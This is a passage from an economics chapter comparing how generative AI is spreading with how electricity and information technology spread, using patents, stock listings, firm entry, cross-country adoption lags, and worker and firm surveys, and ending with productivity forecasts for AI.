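Patents for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, have also surged. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts patent families, each of which groups the filings for a single invention. According to its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), the number published worldwide rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. More were published in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the whole preceding decade.

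The number of valuable inventions has probably grown more slowly than the total number of patent families. Applicants tend to pay for protection in several countries only when they expect an invention to be worth it, and only about 9 percent of the 2025 families had been filed in more than one country. The number of these international families grew by 71 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the total grew by about 170 percent. Some of the gap will close as applicants extend recent filings abroad. Inventors based in China, who mostly file at home, produced about three-quarters of the families published in 2024 and 2025. The Japanese company SoftBank alone published nearly 3,000 families in 2025, equal to about 16 percent of that year's increase.

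WIPO's figures count inventions in generative AI, whereas the third criterion concerns inventions that AI makes easier. The figures would include a better way to train a chatbot, but not necessarily a drug that chemists discovered with a chatbot's help. The patent boom shows that many people are trying to improve and apply the technology, but it is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up invention in other fields.

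### Stock market listings

Jovanovic and Rousseau expected new firms to do well while a general purpose technology spreads, because they have no money tied up in older equipment. They measured firm entry by the value of each year's newly listed companies as a share of the American stock market. New listings surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977.

It is hard to say which era had more entry because Jovanovic and Rousseau's two measures give opposite results. They first divided new listings' share of the stock market by new investment's share of the nation's capital. This ratio reached 6.7 in 1896 but was below 1 for most of the IT era, so new firms look more important during electrification. They then divided the value of new listings by total investment, and this ratio was higher in the IT era. They attribute both results mainly to the growth of the stock market. In the 1890s the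 market was so small that a few listings made up a large part of it, even though their value was small compared with national investment.

The records include the American Stock Exchange only after 1961 and NASDAQ, where many young technology companies trade, only after 1971. Some of the later surge may reflect this wider coverage.

Jovanovic and Rousseau also argue that companies with a very productive new technology list on the stock market sooner because they lose more by waiting. Using founding dates for more than 4,000 companies, they found that the average wait from founding to listing was shorter in the electrification and IT eras than in the middle of the 20th century. Intel listed after 4 years, Microsoft after 11 and Amazon after 3, while Pfizer, which became known for penicillin in the 1940s, took 95 years.

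Among the 22 well-known companies whose dates Jovanovic and Rousseau give, the wait between founding and listing seems to have shortened in the IT era but not during electrification. The median was about 35 years for companies that listed by 1930, 34 years for those that listed between 1931 and 1970, and 4 years for those that listed later. General Motors and General Electric listed fairly quickly, after 9 and 14 years, but Coca-Cola took 33 and Procter & Gamble 92. This is a small group of successful companies, so the larger dataset deserves more weight.

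Jovanovic and Rousseau also checked whether sectors that adopted more of a technology had more new listings, because timing alone cannot show that the technology attracted new firms. For electricity, they compared new listings in 15 manufacturing sectors from 1890 to 1930 with those sectors' electrified horsepower in 1929. For IT, they compared new listings from 1971 to 2001 with IT's share of equipment investment in 2000.

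The slope is positive for both electricity (0.092) and IT (0.131), but neither estimate is statistically significant. The t-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error, are 0.6 and 0.8, below the usual minimum of about 2. Adoption accounts for only 3 percent of the differences between sectors for electricity and 1 percent for IT. With so few sectors, the true slope for electricity could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.2 and 0.4. The regressions therefore provide almost no evidence of a strong link, though they don't rule one out.

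Esposito and Zhang had the same difficulty with data on 84 industries. By 1998, newer firms had added somewhat more jobs in the industries most exposed to automation, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. Across the economy, firms that first became employers in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, but the data do not show that computers were the reason.

Share prices give the theory little support either. The total market value of small companies grew about 7.5 percent a year faster than that of large ones over the long run, but the gap did not widen faster in the two eras than at other times, which Jovanovic and Rousseau call puzzling.

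### New firms and AI

Researchers have found a link between exposure to AI and the entry of new firms, which Jovanovic and Rousseau could not establish for electricity or IT. Esposito and Zhang describe two studies from 2026. Marchesi and Tang estimated that firm formation rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI can help more with starting a company. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries whose tasks are more exposed to AI.

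*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a larger increase, from 29,326 new ventures in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. This only compares the years before and after ChatGPT's release, so other changes could explain part of the increase. Solo founders contributed disproportionately to the growth, and by 2025 their entries had grown nearly 90 percent more than those of teams.

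So far the new firms do not seem to have created many extra jobs. Through the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no more hiring at new establishments in industries exposed to language models than in comparable industries. Hiring may come later, since a founder can develop a product before taking on staff, but the payroll figures would look the same if AI had no effect on hiring. The chapter's measure would miss nearly all of these ventures, because very few firms ever list on a stock exchange.

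Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026, five years after its founding. Intel's wait was similar, and Microsoft's was more than twice as long. But a single listing proves little, partly because the chapter measures entry by the value of newly listed companies. If new listings came to 2 percent of the stock market's value in an ordinary year, one additional company worth another 2 percent would double that share, even if no other AI company listed.

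A company's value can also change quickly after it lists. Microsoft made up more than 2.5 percent of the American stock market in 1998 but 1.5 percent two years later. Amazon, which had listed in 1997, was worth 0.14 percent of the market at the end of 2003. The waves in the chapter lasted decades and included thousands of companies, most of them far less successful than these.

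## Whether later technologies spread faster, and what follows for AI

### Four kinds of speed

Jovanovic and Rousseau's finding that electricity spread faster than IT seems to contradict the common claim that each new technology catches on faster than the last. Both can be true, because "faster" can refer to any of four things:

1. Adoption lag: the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country.
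2. Speed of spread: how fast use rises within a country once the technology has arrived.
3. Growth in intensity of use: how fast adopters come to use the technology more.
4. Productivity delay: the time from arrival until output per hour clearly rises.

Jovanovic and Rousseau mainly measured how fast the technologies spread, and only in the United States. Their shares of horsepower and capital also rise when existing users buy more equipment, so they partly reflect heavier use. The claim that technology spreads ever faster rests mainly on how long after their invention technologies first reached each of many countries. But a technology can reach a country within a year of its invention and still take 50 years to enter most workplaces.

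### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that this lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They warned that it "cannot go on forever". At that rate, a lag of 15 years would shrink to zero for technologies invented about 35 years later.

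Comin and Hobijn inferred when each technology arrived in a country from how its use grew there. Growth tends to be fastest just after a technology arrives, so of two countries with similar incomes, the one where growth is slowing more sharply probably got the technology more recently. American steamship tonnage, for example, grew as if the ships had arrived in 1813, 25 years after the first patent. The method assumes that a given technology follows the same basic curve everywhere, so it cannot show whether the technology spread faster in one country than in another.

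In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), the WIPO economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and clean energy. The table shows some of the average lags they estimated.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
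| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have shrunk more slowly in rich countries, where they were shorter to begin with. In advanced economies, each later year of invention shortens the lag by about 0.68 percent. The estimated equation is:

lag in years = e^(3.673 − 0.00678 × (year of invention − 1820))

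This gives a lag of about 26 years for an invention of 1882, 14 years for one of 1973 and 10 years for one of 2022. At this rate the lag halves about once a century, a much slower decline than the table suggests.

Generative AI has already spread faster than the equation predicts. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and even counting from then, the lag is only about five years.

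Fink and colleagues also report that intensity of use shows no trend in advanced economies, and they conclude that rich countries make full use of technologies from every period. But they measure each country's use of a technology relative to the average for advanced economies, so that average is zero for every technology and cannot show a trend. Whether rich countries now use new technologies more intensively than they once did remains an open question.

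Comparisons between rich and poor countries are more informative, and they show that a short adoption lag doesn't guarantee wide use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the delay before new technologies reached poor countries shrank relative to rich ones, but poor countries fell further behind in how much they used them.

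### Exceptions to the trend

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend. Fink and colleagues' equation for all countries predicts lags of about 18 years for solar power and 14 for electric cars, but the actual averages were 56 and 37. Solar power took longer to arrive than electricity, which was invented 72 years earlier. WIPO cites infrastructure as one reason for such differences, because language models run on the existing internet while electric cars need charging stations. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years just to get from discovery to regulatory approval.

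The choice of invention dates exaggerates the acceleration. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they date 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks from their first public or commercial launch. The lag therefore includes the years of development before launch for solar power but not for 4G.

The data may also leave out recent technologies that spread slowly, because both teams chose technologies that had already spread widely in rich and poor countries. Comin and Mestieri assume that their 25 technologies are representative. Long lags also can't be observed yet for new inventions. The 4G data end in 2023, so they can't include a lag of more than 14 years, whereas a country could wait a century for electricity and still be counted.

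Fink and colleagues estimate that, for inventions after 1990, lags in advanced economies shrank by about 7 percent with each later year of invention, compared with 0.6 percent for earlier inventions. The post-1990 estimate rests on 12 observations of three technologies, all generations of mobile network, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 14 percent to a slight rise. Fink and colleagues advise caution, and I would put no weight on the figure.

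### AI and the PC at work

AI has spread among American workers faster than the PC did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, using questions modeled on earlier government questions about computers. They found that about 40 percent used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. Computers had reached only 20 percent three years after the IBM PC's release, and the internet 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

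Most of AI's early lead came from use outside work. At work, 27 percent used AI in 2024 and 25 percent used computers in 1984, so Bick and colleagues originally said the two had spread about equally fast there. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* says that AI spread faster at work too. In the accompanying FRED series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), work use was 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 31 percent in the fourth. The early lead at work therefore depends on an upward revision of about five points, but by the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached 45 percent.

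The table shows the number of years from several starting dates to the first survey of each technology, and then to the point where about 45 percent of workers used it. In 1993, 46 percent of workers used computers.

| Starting date | Years until first survey (computers 25%, AI 33%) | Years until about 45% of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1971 (microprocessor) | 13 | 22 |
| Computers, 1977 (first mass-market PCs) | 7 | 16 |
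| Computers, 1981 (IBM PC) | 3 | 12 |
| AI, 2017 (transformer) | 7 | 9 |
| AI, 2020 (OpenAI begins selling access to GPT-3) | 4 | 6 |
| AI, 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2 | 4 |

In 2024 the choice of start dates could still reverse the result. Counting from 1981 for the PC and from 2020 for AI put the PC slightly ahead. By 2026 the PC is not ahead for any pair of dates in the table.

Comparing growth rates avoids the problem of starting dates. The share of workers using AI rose from 33 to 45 percent in less than two years, or almost 7 points a year. The share using computers grew by a little over 2 points a year between 1989 and 1993, when it was at a similar level, so AI spread about three times as fast. PC use may have grown even more slowly than this figure suggests, because the government asked about computers of any kind, including terminals connected to mainframes.

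Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports a faster rise, with weekly use of ChatGPT growing from 10 to 30 percent of the US population in about six months. That seems too fast. Bick and colleagues found 19 percent using ChatGPT weekly in late 2024, and another survey they cite found 18 percent in April of that year, well before the point at which Epoch AI estimates that use passed 10 percent.

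Survey results also differ on recent growth in AI use. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Hartley and colleagues report a fall in use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team both report continued increases.

### The Census Bureau's change of question

Firms report much less AI use than workers do, partly because of what the Census Bureau asks them. Until the fall of 2025, its business survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". A company that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounting could reasonably answer no. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) reports that use by this definition rose from 4.6 percent of firms in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025.

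In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use in any business function, and the share reporting use jumped to 17.3 percent. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports between 17 and 20 percent from December to May. By early October 2026 the share was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the bureau's data.

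Within each series, AI use grew fairly steadily, by about 60 percent a year under the old question and 50 percent under the new one. A chart that joined the two series would instead show it growing almost two and a half times in 13 months. Measured in percentage points, adoption did speed up, from about 3 points a year to 8.

The average firm is also much smaller than the average worker's employer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that the share of firms using AI had reached 40.7 percent by October 2026 among those with at least 250 employees. Some employees also use AI without a formal decision by their firm.

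### Many users, few tasks

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe AI use as widespread but shallow. They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70 percent in only about one in six. The highest rate for any task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, while nobody in the sample used AI for tasks such as driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients.

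Differences between sectors remain large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI, about three times the rate for all firms. But AI may be spreading more evenly than computers did. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that computer use in 1984 was more concentrated in a few occupations than AI use was in 2024. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's test of evenness, AI would therefore resemble electricity more than the computer did, although their test compares sectors and this finding concerns occupations.

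AI use is also narrow within firms. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Intensity of AI use has grown much more slowly than the number of users. According to The FRED Blog, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Assisted hours per weekly user therefore grew by about 10 percent. IT followed the opposite pattern in the 1990s, when growth in the number of users slowed and existing users bought more equipment.

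The average may understate how much AI use is deepening, because new users tend to use AI for fewer tasks than experienced users and pull the average down. Hours are also a poor measure of how much people use AI agents, which can work for long periods without supervision.

### Arguments for and against a fast AI boom

Anthropic's 2025 *Economic Index* report attributes AI's rapid adoption to its low barriers to entry. AI runs on existing devices and networks, and people can use it by typing or speaking, with little training. It therefore avoids much of the wiring and learning that slowed the adoption of electricity and the PC, and its falling price makes adoption even easier.

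These advantages explain a short adoption lag and a fast spread among individuals, but they are a much weaker guide to how soon firms will reorganize around AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions change slowly, however quickly the technology improves. They object to comparing AI with the PC by counting users, since someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

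The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that firms first use AI for "point solutions", which improve one step and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Factory owners did much the same when they first attached an electric motor to their old shafts. Larger gains, the economists argue, require a new system, which takes longer to design and threatens people who benefit from the old one.

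The evidence on tasks and business functions fits the slower view for now. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Neither electricity nor IT had produced a productivity surge four years after its starting date either, so these results do not show that AI's delay will be as long as electricity's.

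AI use may also deepen. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers who use it for one task are more likely to try it on others. Use will deepen with experience if the main obstacle is learning the basics, but individual experience will help much less if the obstacle is how firms organize work.

Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto conclude in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general purpose technology and an invention that improves research itself, like the microscope. That is a reason to expect large gains eventually, but they may not come soon, since the dynamo's gains were long delayed.

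### Forecasts that borrow an adoption path

Some forecasters use the history of earlier technologies to predict how many firms or workers will adopt AI. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief used earlier general purpose technologies to choose plausible rates at which firms would adopt AI over ten years. They combined these rates with estimates of how much AI improves individual tasks and how many tasks it can help with. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour, depending on assumptions about adoption and what AI can do.

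A simple calculation shows how much AI's projected effect depends on which earlier technology's path it follows. In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI, and it saved 2.2 percent of all work hours, or about 4.9 percent of users' hours. The calculation assumes that all the time saved becomes extra output. In ten years, the share of workers using AI will reach 56 percent if it follows computer use at work after 1993, or about 70 percent if it follows electric service in homes after 1922.

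| Adoption path | Workers using AI in 2036 | Added growth if savings per user stay the same (points a year) | Added growth if savings per user double (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at work, from 1993 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Electric service in homes, from 1922 | 70% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Using electricity's path instead of the computer's roughly doubles the gain, but doubling the savings per user raises it about four- to sixfold. Nearly half of workers already use AI, so the number of users can only about double. Further growth has to come mostly from larger savings per user, and neither historical path provides any information about those. On either path, the gain can reach the OECD's range only if savings per user rise well above what workers now report.
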